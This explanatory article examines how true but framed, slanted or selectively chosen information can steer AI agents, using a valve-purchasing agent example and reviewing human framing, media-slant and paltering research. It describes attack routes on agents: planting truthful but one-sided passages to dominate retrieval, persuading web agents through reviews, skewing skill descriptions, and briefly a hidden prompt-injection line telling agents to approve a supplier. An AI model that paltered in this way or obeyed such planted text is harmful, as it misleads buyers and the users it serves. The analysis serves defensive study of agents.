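# Framing and slant: steering AI models with true information

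## How can true information be used to mislead a model?

Framing means presenting information so that some aspects stand out, without changing the facts. Social scientists have studied its effects on people for decades, in surveys, medical choices and political campaigns. More recently, researchers have begun studying its effects on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can draw only on its training and the text it is given, so whoever words or selects that text has some influence over the answer, even without stating anything false.

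Suppose that a manufacturer uses an AI agent, a language model that acts on its own through tools such as search, email or an ordering system, to buy pressure valves. One supplier has test results for ten batches of valves, of which eight passed and two failed. The agent reads a page about the supplier and then either orders or declines. The supplier wants the order, a competitor wants to prevent it, and neither will state anything false. They can still mislead the agent in four ways.

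| Route | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| None (plain statement) | Eight of the ten batches passed the pressure test. |
| Rewording | Two of the ten batches failed the pressure test. |
| Praise or alarm | An impressive eight of the ten batches passed the pressure test. |
| Change of named source | According to an accredited outside laboratory, eight of the ten batches passed the pressure test. |
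| Selection | The March, May and June batches passed the pressure test. |

### What each route holds fixed

Rewording changes the language of a statement but keeps every claim. If the reader knows that there were ten batches and that each either passed or failed, "eight passed" and "two failed" give the same information. Scholars of political communication call this equivalence framing. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) gives the example of a policy that two-thirds of voters favour or one-third oppose. The two versions usually differ in valence, which is how favourable or unfavourable they sound towards their subject. They can also differ only in scale, as when a seller quotes a price in cents instead of dollars. It is easy to break the equivalence by accident, for example by leaving out the total, because "eight batches passed" could describe ten tests or forty.

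Praise and alarm leave the ten results unchanged and add words, such as "impressive", that can't be shown to be true or false. In practice, evaluations are hard to separate from factual claims. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind catalogue of ways to manipulate agents, mention "the industry-standard solution" as a phrase that sounds objective but works as a superlative. A buyer could check whether most of the industry uses the product. If it doesn't, the phrase is false and falls outside the four routes.

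A source label leaves the sentence about the valves unchanged and adds a fact about who vouches for it. That fact may be relevant, since an outside laboratory has less reason than the supplier to hide failures, or irrelevant, as when the page names the city where the laboratory has its offices. The supplier can choose between truthful labels only if more than one applies, for example if its own staff ran the tests and an outside laboratory reviewed and published them. An experimenter can isolate the label's effect by attaching different names to the same text, but most of those names will be false, so a supplier that refuses to lie cannot use this method.

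Selection keeps each item true but changes which items the agent sees. It is effective because the visible text reveals little about how the items were chosen. If someone drew three of the ten results at random, all three would be passes 47% of the time (56 of the 120 possible draws). For a much worse supplier, with only three passes in ten, the chance would be 1 in 120, so three passes from a random draw would be good evidence of the better supplier. But when the suppliers choose the results, both can show three passes every time, and their pages read alike. An agent that treats the three results as a fair sample will overrate the worse supplier, and the three sentences contain nothing it could use to correct the mistake.

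Selection is the extreme case of what Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls emphasis framing, in which a speaker stresses some of the relevant considerations and the audience bases its opinion on those. For instance, people's views of a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they hear about it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. A speaker can do this without omitting anything. The valve supplier could print all ten results, with the passes in the opening paragraph and the failures in an appendix. Experiments on political framing have mostly tested emphasis frames rather than equivalence frames, by a ratio of about nine to one according to a 2018 review that Brugman co-wrote.

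Slant is the broader word for a systematic lean towards one side, whether through wording, tone, emphasis or selection. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) use "paltering" for the active use of true statements to create a false impression, and distinguish it from lying and from passively omitting relevant facts. A supplier is paltering if it answers "How reliable are your valves?" with the three good months, whereas never publishing the two failures is omission. Both may leave the agent with the same picture.

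### The invariance test

The usual standard for judging whether presentation has affected a decision comes from the theory of rational choice. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call it the principle of invariance: however someone describes a choice, the option that the decision maker prefers should stay the same. Let F stand for the facts, p1 and p2 for two presentations of them, and D for the decision. The decision is invariant if

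D(F, p1) = D(F, p2).

Tversky and Kahneman considered the principle so basic that theorists tend to assume it without stating it as an axiom. They counted two descriptions as the same problem if the decision maker would, on reflection, see them that way. A language model's considered view is hard to determine, so in practice the experimenter decides what counts as the same F, and experimenters differ in how strict they are.

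Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, use a strict test. They pair a statement such as "80% chance of success" with "20% chance of not succeeding" and leave the rest of the scenario unchanged. Two people checked every scenario for stray differences. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, allow much freer rewriting, such as changing "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate". They count this as preserving the facts. They used a language model to check that the rewrites did so, and compared its grades with human ones. A reader could reasonably object that a harmful ideology and a contested idea are different things, in which case a model that changes its decision is responding partly to a change in F.

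The test also doesn't apply equally well to all four routes. It applies directly to rewording, and to praise if the adjectives carry no information. A new source label adds information to F, so a different decision need not violate invariance. With selection, the agent receives only a subset of F, either S1 or S2, and D(S1) and D(S2) may differ even if the decision procedure is perfectly invariant, because the evidence is different. An agent could therefore pass every rewording test and remain open to steering by selection. Even when invariance fails, the agent may not have made a mistake, since a writer's choice of words can itself be informative.

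### Counting the flips

The simplest measure of sensitivity is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes when only the presentation changes:

flip rate = (cases where D(F, p1) ≠ D(F, p2)) / (all cases).

Some answers would flip under any rewording, because language models are sensitive to trivial changes in phrasing and can answer differently even when the text is identical. Researchers therefore also measure how often answers flip under neutral rewording, called the paraphrase baseline, and subtract it.

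In a hypothetical set of 200 supplier files, the purchasing agent orders in 120 when given the plain statement. Presenting the same figures as failures instead of passes changes 60 decisions, a flip rate of 30%. A neutral paraphrase of the plain statement ("In the pressure test, eight batches out of ten passed") changes 24, or 12%. The estimated effect of framing is the difference, 18 percentage points. This estimate applies to the whole set and does not identify which 36 decisions changed because of the framing.

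Subtracting the baseline can change the conclusion. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, Hwang and colleagues report that retelling a scenario in the light of different values flipped 39.9% of decisions, against 18.0% for plain paraphrase. Making the consequences more vivid flipped 17.4%, against a baseline of 18.5%, so there is no sign that vividness did anything beyond what any rewording does. Without the baseline, that 17.4% would have looked like a framing effect. As a different kind of check, Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt three times and found that answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed with each other far more than repeated answers to one version did.

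A flip rate doesn't measure the direction of the changes, which matters to an interested party. Suppose that, of the 60 changed decisions, 51 went from ordering to declining and 9 went the other way. Orders would fall from 120 to 78, a large gain for the competitor who chose the wording. If the flips had split 30 to 30, the flip rate would be the same but the competitor would have gained nothing. Some studies therefore compare how often models choose each option instead. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares how often each model picks a safe option over a gamble when the text describes gains and when it describes losses. Before most of the runs, its researchers decided that a gap of 10 percentage points would be small enough to matter little in practice.

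The size of the framing effect also depends on what counts as a changed decision. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested could answer yes, no or uncertain. Switching between gain and loss wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, but only 0.63% went from yes to no or from no to yes. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain". If a purchasing agent sends uncertain cases to a human buyer, the 32.4% figure measures extra work and delay as much as wrong orders. If the agent treats "uncertain" as a refusal, the figure is much closer to a count of lost sales.

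### Who can put text in front of a model

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. Here, the attacker can influence some of the text a model reads but cannot alter the model. The attacker is also assumed not to state falsehoods or give the model instructions.

The opportunity to mislead a model with true information often arises through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers from documents fetched for the question. Software converts the question and each stored passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect their content. It then ranks the passages by how closely their embeddings match the question's and places the top few in the model's input. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, study an attacker who can only add a limited number of passages to the collection. The attacker cannot edit existing passages,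 change the ranking rule or see inside the model.

That is enough to select what the model reads without deleting anything, because space in the input is limited and including one passage means leaving out another. If the purchasing agent reads the five closest matches, a supplier can publish five truthful pages, each about a batch that passed and each worded like a buyer's question. The report on the two failures stays online, but it ranks sixth, so the agent doesn't read it.

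Other openings need no retrieval system in this narrow sense. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests agents on copies of Amazon, Gmail, LinkedIn and three other services, because users of such sites can write reviews, comments, posts and profiles that a visiting agent will read. Developers of agent "skills", add-ons that an agent picks from a public registry, write the descriptions that the agent uses to choose. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) tests how much a description can sway that choice by adding one sentence to it and leaving the skill's function unchanged. One type of added sentence exaggerates what the skill can do, so it doesn't belong among the four routes.

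The ways an attacker can mislead a model depend on what the attacker controls. The supplier controls every word of its own page but cannot take down a competitor's. A marketplace or search service may be unable to rewrite anyone's page, but it can decide which pages the agent sees. Franklin and colleagues expect companies to seek covert endorsements of their products, and they also list criminals after private data and states that spread misinformation. Companies have the most obvious use for true text, because customers and regulators may hold a false claim against them.

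Misleading a model with true information can look like two better-known attacks. In the first, the attacker plants a falsehood, such as "All ten batches passed", where the model will retrieve it. The second, prompt injection, hides instructions to a model in the text it reads. For example, a line in the page's code, invisible to human visitors, might tell purchasing agents to approve the supplier. In the first case, a defender can look for a claim that the evidence contradicts, and in the second, for a command where there should only be information. The page about March, May and June contains neither. Franklin and colleagues accordingly put biased phrasing and framing in a different class from both fabricated statements and embedded commands, while *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) uses one term for manipulation by false, biased or incomplete information.

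### Slant that nobody aimed at a model

Most slanted text was not written with a model in mind. *Ideology in the News Media*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how news reports based on the same facts can leave very different impressions through selective omission, word choice and how much credibility they give the main source. The valve supplier could use similar methods. In news, much of the motive for slant comes from readers, who tend to choose outlets that agree with their politics and don't feel they give up quality by doing so. An agent that searches the news therefore reads reports slanted partly to suit their human readers.

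Ordinary slant and deliberate attack should be measured differently. For ordinary slant, the relevant figure is the average effect over typical texts, and leanings in opposite directions may partly cancel. But if the trade press happens to admire the supplier, the agent will read a one-sided set of articles even without an attacker. A deliberate attacker can try many truthful wordings and keep the one that works best, so an average over typical texts may understate the danger. The attacker's passages will also all lean the same way, which Wu and Saxena make a condition of their attack.

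An average can also overstate the danger. In most framing experiments the researcher controls the whole prompt, but a supplier may control only one page among twenty and be unable to see how the agent responds to it. To show that a supplier could get the agent to place an order, an experiment has to give the supplier only the access a real one would have, then count how often the decision moves in the supplier's favor.

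## How strongly do framing and slanted news move people?

Researchers who test language models for framing borrow many of their methods, and sometimes the exact questions, from experiments on people. The best-known question comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as lives lost.

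| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% of 152 students |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance of no deaths, 2/3 chance of 600 deaths | 22% of 155 students |

The two sure options describe the same outcome, since 400 of the 600 people die if 200 survive. The two gambles are also equivalent. Yet support for the sure option fell by 50 percentage points when the outcomes were described as deaths rather than survivors. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

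They explained it with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. If n lives had a subjective weight of √n, for example, saving 200 people for certain would be worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 would be worth only 8.2, so people would prefer the sure option. In the other version, 400 certain deaths would weigh 20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths would weigh 16.3, so the gamble would seem less bad. The facts are the same in both versions, but people tend to count from 600 deaths when they read "saved" and from none when they read "die".

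A description can also make a chance look like a certainty. In another of their experiments, 42% of people preferred a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. A different group played a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with nothing. Before the game began, they had to choose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 if they reached the second stage. The overall odds are the same as in the first experiment, but 74% chose the $30. One participant in ten, picked at random beforehand, played for real money.

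Later studies of the disease problem find an effect in the same direction, but usually a smaller one. Klein and colleagues (2014), in the first "Many Labs" replication project, ran the problem on 36 samples with more than 6,000 people. They found a Cohen's d (the difference between two groups in standard deviations) of about 0.6, roughly half the original effect. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gap was somewhat over 25 percentage points instead of 50. Kühberger (1998) pooled 136 papers on gain and loss framing, with nearly 30,000 participants, and found a small to moderate effect overall, with large differences between experimental designs. The original 50-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of the effect that a new pair of equivalent descriptions will have.

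### Emphasis and competition

Journalists and politicians mostly frame through emphasis rather than by choosing between logically equivalent sentences. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selection and salience, meaning that a writer picks out certain parts of a situation and makes them prominent in the text. Many communication scholars still use this definition. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. For example, a trade magazine could accurately report the two failed valve batches either as a story about a careless supplier, which suggests buying elsewhere, or as one about an unusually harsh new test, which suggests testing again.

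Selection and salience are hard to separate in an experiment. If one group reads about free speech and another about public safety, the groups differ in what they know as well as in what stands out to them. Leeper and Slothuus argued in a 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. If they are right, many results published as framing effects are partly the effect of giving people new information.

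Early experiments also tended to show each participant only one side, which is rare in a political campaign. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, varied the number, strength and direction of the arguments that people read about a plan to manage urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Other people had rated the strength of the arguments in advance. For urban growth, preserving open space was a strong argument in favour and economic cost a strong one against. The strength of an argument mattered more than how often people read it. Two strong opposing arguments could roughly offset each other, but a weak reply did little against a strong argument. A reader who has seen both sides may therefore still lean heavily towards the side with the stronger arguments.

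Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing:

| What the experiments measured | Size of the framing effect |
|---|---|
| Political attitudes | Medium |
| Emotions | Medium |
| Behaviour | Negligible |
| Studies in which frames competed | Small |

Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that politicians and the media can influence citizens through framing, but only within limits. Framing plausibly changes attitudes more than behaviour because a slightly more favourable view of a policy rarely outweighs habit, effort or party loyalty when someone has to act. Researchers who measure only opinions, immediately after people read a one-sided text, are therefore testing framing under the conditions where it appears strongest.

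### Slanted news outside the laboratory

Newspaper readers are exposed to a paper's slant every day for years, which laboratory experiments can't reproduce. To study slant on that scale, economists first had to measure it without relying on their own political judgement. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) did this by comparing the language of newspapers with that of members of Congress. Republicans tended to say "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax". When discussing a proposed change to Social Security, the public pension system, Republicans tended to say "personal accounts" where Democrats said "private accounts".

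They searched the 2005 record of congressional speeches for two- and three-word phrases that one party used much more than the other, and kept 1,000 of them. For each phrase p, they estimated how its frequency varied with the politics of the speaker's constituency, measured by George W. Bush's share of the vote there in 2004. This gave a starting level a and a slope b for each phrase. If f is how often newspaper n used the phrase, relative to the others, the newspaper's slant is

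slant(n) = Σ b(p) × [f(p, n) − a(p)] / Σ b(p)²,

with both sums taken over all the phrases. A newspaper that used the phrases exactly as a politician from a constituency with a 60% Bush vote would be expected to use them scores 0.6. Across more than 400 American dailies, readers' political preferences accounted for about a fifth of the variation in slant, and the identity of the owner for far less.

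The method takes little work and is easy to repeat, and researchers don't have to judge which newspaper is right. But it measures only how closely a newspaper's language resembles partisan speech. A newspaper could score as neutral while leaving out every fact that embarrasses one party. Another could score as slanted because it quotes one party's politicians at length to criticise them.

Conservatives may simply prefer conservative news, so measuring slant does not show that it changes anyone's mind. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), addressed this problem by studying the uneven spread of Fox News, a conservative channel that started in October 1996. By the 2000 presidential election, some cable companies carried it and others did not, often in neighbouring towns that had voted alike before. Across 9,256 towns, they found that the Republican share of the presidential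 vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 where Fox News was available than where it was not.

Most people in those towns did not watch the channel, so the effect on each viewer was larger than the shift in the overall vote suggests. If a tenth of voters watch and the vote moves by half a point, about one viewer in twenty has changed their vote. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide mainly because surveys differed greatly on how many people watched.

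This is better evidence of an effect on behaviour than most framing experiments offer, but it concerns a whole television channel. Viewers were exposed at once to its choice of stories, its wording, its commentators' opinions and any mistakes it made. It is impossible to tell from the votes how much each contributed, or what the effect would have been if everything the channel broadcast had been true.

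### Accurate stories about vaccines

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand came closer to separating misleading text from false text in a 2024 study in *Science*. They asked which Facebook links had done most to discourage Americans from getting vaccinated against COVID-19. They reasoned that a story must be persuasive and have readers to do much harm, so they measured persuasiveness and readership separately.

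To measure persuasion, they showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and recorded how each one affected people's intention to get vaccinated. Iyer (2024) reports in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* that headlines containing false information lowered intentions by 1.5 percentage points. But falsehood alone did not account for the effect. The reliable predictor was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), a press release from Allen and Rand's institution. Accurate headlines can also suggest that a vaccine is bad for people's health.

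Allen and her colleagues then used the survey results, ratings from other participants and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that were popular on Facebook from January to March 2021. They combined each prediction with the number of views:

impact per user = (views / users) × average effect per view.

Links that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. That is 0.037 views for each of about 233 million American users. Multiplying by the 1.5 points from the survey gives a drop of about 0.06 points per user, close to the 0.05 that the researchers calculated link by link. For unflagged vaccine-sceptical links, the researchers estimated a drop of 2.28 points, 46 times as large, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.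 The flagged links were more persuasive per view, but far fewer people saw them.

One *Chicago Tribune* article received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. Its headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that the government was investigating. If each view of that headline had about a sixth of the effect of a view of a flagged link, the headline would have done as much total damage as all the flagged links.

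Nothing in the headline was false, but a single death after vaccination is weak evidence about the vaccine. If 1% of a population dies in an ordinary year, about 3,800 of every 10 million people will die in any given fortnight, whether or not they have just been vaccinated. A headline has no room for that comparison. The article did say that the cause of death was uncertain, but many people will not have read it. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that people share more than 75% of links on social media without opening them.

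The 46-fold figure compares links that fact-checkers flagged with links they didn't, and some unflagged links may be false because fact-checkers cannot examine everything. The data cover only links, not photos, videos or posts that people made directly on Facebook, where the balance may have been different. The calculation also adds up the effects of repeated views, so 2.28 points is too high if a person's tenth alarming headline has less effect than the first.

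Other experiments have found weaker effects from single messages. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which seeing one true or false item about vaccination did not significantly change people's willingness to have a COVID vaccine. In its consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, the American Psychological Association also judges the average effect of misinformation on intentions to be small. These results are compatible with the Facebook estimate, since an experiment of ordinary size can easily miss a shift of one or two points, and a shift that small matters across hundreds of millions of views. But they make the step from intentions to actual vaccinations harder to trust. MIT Sloan's figure of up to 3 million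 additional vaccinations without the sceptical content depends on that step and comes from an exploratory analysis.

### Deceiving with true statements

People who wrote misleading headlines on Facebook may have wanted only clicks. Rogers and colleagues studied people who mislead on purpose, and compared paltering directly with lying. They recruited 80 students to sell imaginary land face to face. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. Each buyer secretly worked for the researchers and planned to develop the land commercially.

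The sellers had been told to ask about this. Some buyers told the truth, and others falsely said they would build homes. The palterers talked about their past, beginning with "We have only ever developed residential property before", which was true but did not answer the question.

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then expected commercial use | Average lowest price the seller would accept |
|---|---|---|
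| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.46 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million |

Paltering lowered the price by $7.18 million, about 85% as much as lying did. The difference between paltering and lying was not statistically significant, but with fewer than 30 sellers in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted the palterers as much as the honest buyers. Afterwards, they trusted the palterers much less and were much less willing to negotiate with them again.

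People also seem more willing to palter than to lie. In an online experiment, Rogers and colleagues asked 550 participants to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start. Among those who could either be honest or send a true but evasive message about how well the car had started in the cold last week, 71% chose to mislead the buyer. Only 55% did when the alternative to honesty was a lie, even though lying gave them an 80% chance of winning a $1 bonus and paltering gave 60%. A company that would never publish a false test result might therefore be comfortable publishing a flattering selection of true ones.

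Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. Her four collaborators recorded who had gathered the data for this paper on a Many Co-Authors page, *Living #49*. Three said that she had been involved in collecting data for only one of its studies, and the fourth did not know. That study, which was separate from the land and car experiments, was a survey of executives, 52% of whom said that they paltered in at least some of their negotiations.

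### From people to models

Most of these experiments show each person only one version, because someone who reads "200 saved" and then "400 die" may notice the match. The results therefore show the difference between groups but don't show how many individuals would have changed their answer. In the disease problem, if the two groups were otherwise alike, 72% against 22% means that at least 50% of people would have switched, but the figure could be as high as 94% if some switched in the opposite direction. A researcher can give a language model both versions in separate sessions, with no memory between them, and count how often its answer changes. This flip rate is a different quantity from the gap between two groups of people, so comparing the model with people requires calculating the gap for the model too.

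Studies of people and studies of models also differ in what they sample. A survey of 150 students covers 150 people with different values and experiences, while 150 runs of one model show only how consistently that model responds. A narrow margin of error from those runs doesn't apply to other models, or to the next version of the same one.

A model may show the same framing effect as people for a different reason. The disease problem has been in textbooks for decades, so a model may have seen it and its results many times in training. It could repeat the published answers, or recognise the puzzle and give the same answer under both framings. In either case, we would learn little about how it handles unfamiliar text, such as a page about pressure valves. Even if the problem is reworded, the model could prefer sure gains because it imitates how people write about risk, without having anything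 like the subjective values in prospect theory.

The human effect sizes don't carry over to AI agents either. Framing hardly changes what people do, but people have to go and vote or visit a clinic, which leaves time for habit and second thoughts to intervene. An agent with access to an ordering system can turn a judgement into a purchase in the next step. Framing might therefore be more dangerous for agents than for people, unless developers add a pause or an independent check. Only experiments on agents can measure this difference.

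Once the land sellers discovered the trick, they became wary of the buyer. An agent may lack this further protection. A purchasing agent that starts each order with no record of earlier ones will read the supplier's next page no more cautiously than the first.

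## When is it an error to be moved by a frame?

Under the principle of invariance, it is an error to change one's answer between two equivalent descriptions. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that this principle rests on two assumptions that often fail: that the choice of description gives the reader no further information, and that the decision maker's values are precise enough to single out one best option.

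### What a choice of words gives away

A half-full cup is also half empty, but people are more likely to call it "half empty" if it was full a moment ago. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, call this information leakage, because a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can reveal something about what the speaker knows or thinks. A rational listener should respond to that information if it is relevant to the decision.

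The argument takes one step of probability. Let C be some condition that matters to the listener, and let "A" and "B" be the two wordings. If speakers say "A" more often when C is true than when it is false, then by Bayes' rule

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

In one of their experiments, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white, and others had the reverse. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected.

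Suppose a listener considers both dice equally likely and hears "black came up three times out of six". The chance that the die had only one black side is then 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or 70%. If the speaker had reported three whites instead, the chance would be 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or 21%. Both reports describe the same rolls, but a listener who ignored the wording would be ignoring evidence about the die.

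Speakers can also reveal an opinion through their choice of wording. Earlier researchers had found that people gave a larger budget to a research team with 30 successes in 50 projects than to one with 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie reversed the task and asked people to describe a team that was either brilliant or hopeless, with the same record in both cases. People were more likely to mention successes when the team was brilliant. If a disinterested engineer writes that two of ten valve batches failed, a buyer can reasonably suspect that two is more than usual.

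There is good evidence that listeners do draw such inferences. McKenzie and colleagues found that people valued a basketball player more if he "made 40%" of his shots than if he "missed 60%". A second group guessed how well a typical player shoots, and guessed lower after reading "made". A third group saw both of the player's figures, so neither frame was favored, along with one of the second group's guesses. Those shown a guess from someone who had read "made" rated the player higher. In a follow-up, the effect was much smaller among people who knew basketball well, presumably because they already knew what was typical, but a framed question about medicine swayed them as much as anyone else.

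The account works best for a single proportion. In the disease problem, the same wording covers both programmes, so it is unclear why "saved" should imply a recommendation of the certain one. Sher and McKenzie leave this question open. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* discusses another flaw in the problem. The certain option, "200 people will be saved", doesn't mention the other 400, whereas the gamble states both outcomes. Adding what happens to the 400 changes the effect radically.

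McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether people, on reflection, want to treat equivalent descriptions alike. Participants rated ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. After seeing the two descriptions side by side, only 15% of participants changed an answer. In another experiment, just over half thought a patient would do well to be influenced by whether a doctor said "80% cured" or "20% remain sick".

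### Random wording and interested speakers

The choice of frame carries information only if speakers choose their words for reasons connected with the facts. In a framing experiment, experimenters assign the versions at random, so the wording carries no information. But participants usually don't know this, so they may be responding sensibly to what looks like an ordinary speaker. The same may be true of a language model that receives a test prompt.

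One way to check is to tell people that the wording carries no information. Leong, in a dissertation chapter written with McKenzie, asked 439 students to value the basketball player. Half read that a fellow recruiter had chosen between "made" and "missed", and half read that a computer had chosen at random. The framing effect was about the same in both groups. The second group's response is hard to defend as rational updating, because they knew the word was random. Leong and McKenzie suspect that the inference is too fast and automatic for explicit knowledge to correct.

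A speaker's wording also stops being evidence about the facts when the speaker has a stake in the answer. Suppose someone will be paid if the listener decides that the die had one black side. That speaker will say "black came up three times" whichever die it was, so the listener should stay at 50%. Similarly, if a supplier always writes "eight passed", the buyer learns nothing from that wording, but should take notice if the supplier writes "two failed".

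People handle interested speakers better than random ones. Leong and McKenzie had 73 pairs of students play a game about two cups of water. The speaker saw both and described one by how full or how empty it was. The listener then guessed whether that cup was fuller or emptier than the other.

| Who earned a point | Guessed "fuller" after the "full" wording | Guessed "fuller" after the "empty" wording |
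|---|---|---|
| Both players, if the guess was right | 76% | 33% |
| Listener if the guess was right, speaker if it was wrong | 51% | 50% |

The listeners got feedback after every round, unlike most readers of a product page. But Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, found a similar pattern in six experiments with 1,211 people. Putting the speaker and listener in competition consistently weakened the framing effect, while limiting the speaker's choice of wording did so only occasionally. An agent that reads a supplier's page as it would read a neutral engineer's note therefore makes a mistake that people can avoid, at least when the conflict of interest is obvious.

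### When either answer would do

The other assumption behind invariance is that one option is best. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact figure in mind. At $15, buying and not buying are both acceptable, so a description that tips the decision does not lead to a worse choice. An agent is in a similar position if its user has never said how much extra reliability is worth.

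Choices that are harmless one at a time can still add up to a loss. Suppose the shopper reads a warm description and pays $18 for the hat, then reads a cold one and sells it back for $12. Both prices are within the acceptable range, but the shopper has lost $6. McKenzie and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that people often protect themselves by sticking to their earlier decisions. An agent that keeps no record of its earlier decisions can't do this. A seller who can reliably tip close decisions can also charge nearly $20 every time.

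### Five favourable reports out of ten

With selection, we can calculate how far the agent's beliefs should move. Suppose a valve is initially equally likely to be good or bad, and there are ten independent reports on it. Each report is favourable with probability 2/3 if the valve is good and 1/3 if it is bad. The agent sees five reports, all favourable.

Taken at face value, each report doubles the odds that the valve is good. Five of them give odds of 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or a probability of 32/33, about 97%.

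Now suppose that the supplier picked the five. It had all ten reports and room for five, and would have filled the space with favourable ones whenever it could. The agent then learns only that at least five of the ten are favourable:

P(at least 5 | good) = Σ C(10, k) (2/3)ᵏ (1/3)¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.923, summing from k = 5 to 10

P(at least 5 | bad) ≈ 0.213, by the same sum with 1/3 and 2/3 exchanged

P(good | at least 5) = 0.923 / (0.923 + 0.213) ≈ 81%.

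If the agent could read all ten and found five favourable and five unfavourable, they would cancel out and leave it at 50%.

The gap between 97% and 81% comes from a reasoning error. Of all the valves for which the supplier can show five favourable reports, 19% are bad, while the trusting agent expects 3% to be bad. The gap between 81% and 50% does not come from an error, because 81% is the right answer for someone who knows how the supplier chose the reports but can't see the rest. Better reasoning can't close that gap without the missing reports.

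How confident the agent should be also depends heavily on how many reports the supplier had to choose from. If there were twenty instead of ten, even a bad valve would get at least five favourable reports 85% of the time, so seeing five should raise the agent's confidence in the valve only from 50% to 54%.

### When silence counts as bad news

A supplier with unlimited space is less able to mislead buyers. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that buyers may expect any product information a seller withholds to be unfavourable. In the valve example, suppose that the supplier can publish as many of the ten reports as it likes and the buyer can verify each one. A supplier with ten favourable reports will publish them all, giving odds of 1,024 to 1. A supplier with nine can't fake a tenth, but it will publish all nine so that buyers don't mistake it for one with eight. The same reasoning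 applies to a supplier with eight, and so on.

Economists call this unravelling. Under these conditions, a buyer who sees five favourable reports should conclude that the other five are unfavourable and arrive at 50%, as it would after reading all ten, so the supplier gains nothing by hiding the unfavourable reports.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The buyer has to know that ten reports exist, that the supplier has them all, and that publishing them would cost little. The buyer also has to know what the supplier wants and infer that the missing reports are unfavourable. If some batches might not have been tested, a supplier with bad results can pass for one with no results. An agent that reads the top five search results is even further from meeting these conditions, since most pages are missing only for lack of space.

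*Strategic Argumentation*, a theoretical paper, drops the assumption that the reader knows how much there is to disclose. An expert who may be biased chooses which arguments to reveal, and the decision maker can verify each revealed argument but not how many exist. In every equilibrium (a stable outcome in which neither side would gain by acting differently), a biased expert exaggerates in favour of their preferred option but still reveals some unfavourable arguments. One plausible reason is that an honest expert would too. A supplier's page that admits a few weaknesses may therefore still be a biased selection.

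### Supplying the interpretation

A reader who has all the data can still be wrong about what they mean. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies a persuader who neither hides nor changes data but proposes a way to interpret them. The paper calls this interpretation a model, in the statistical sense.

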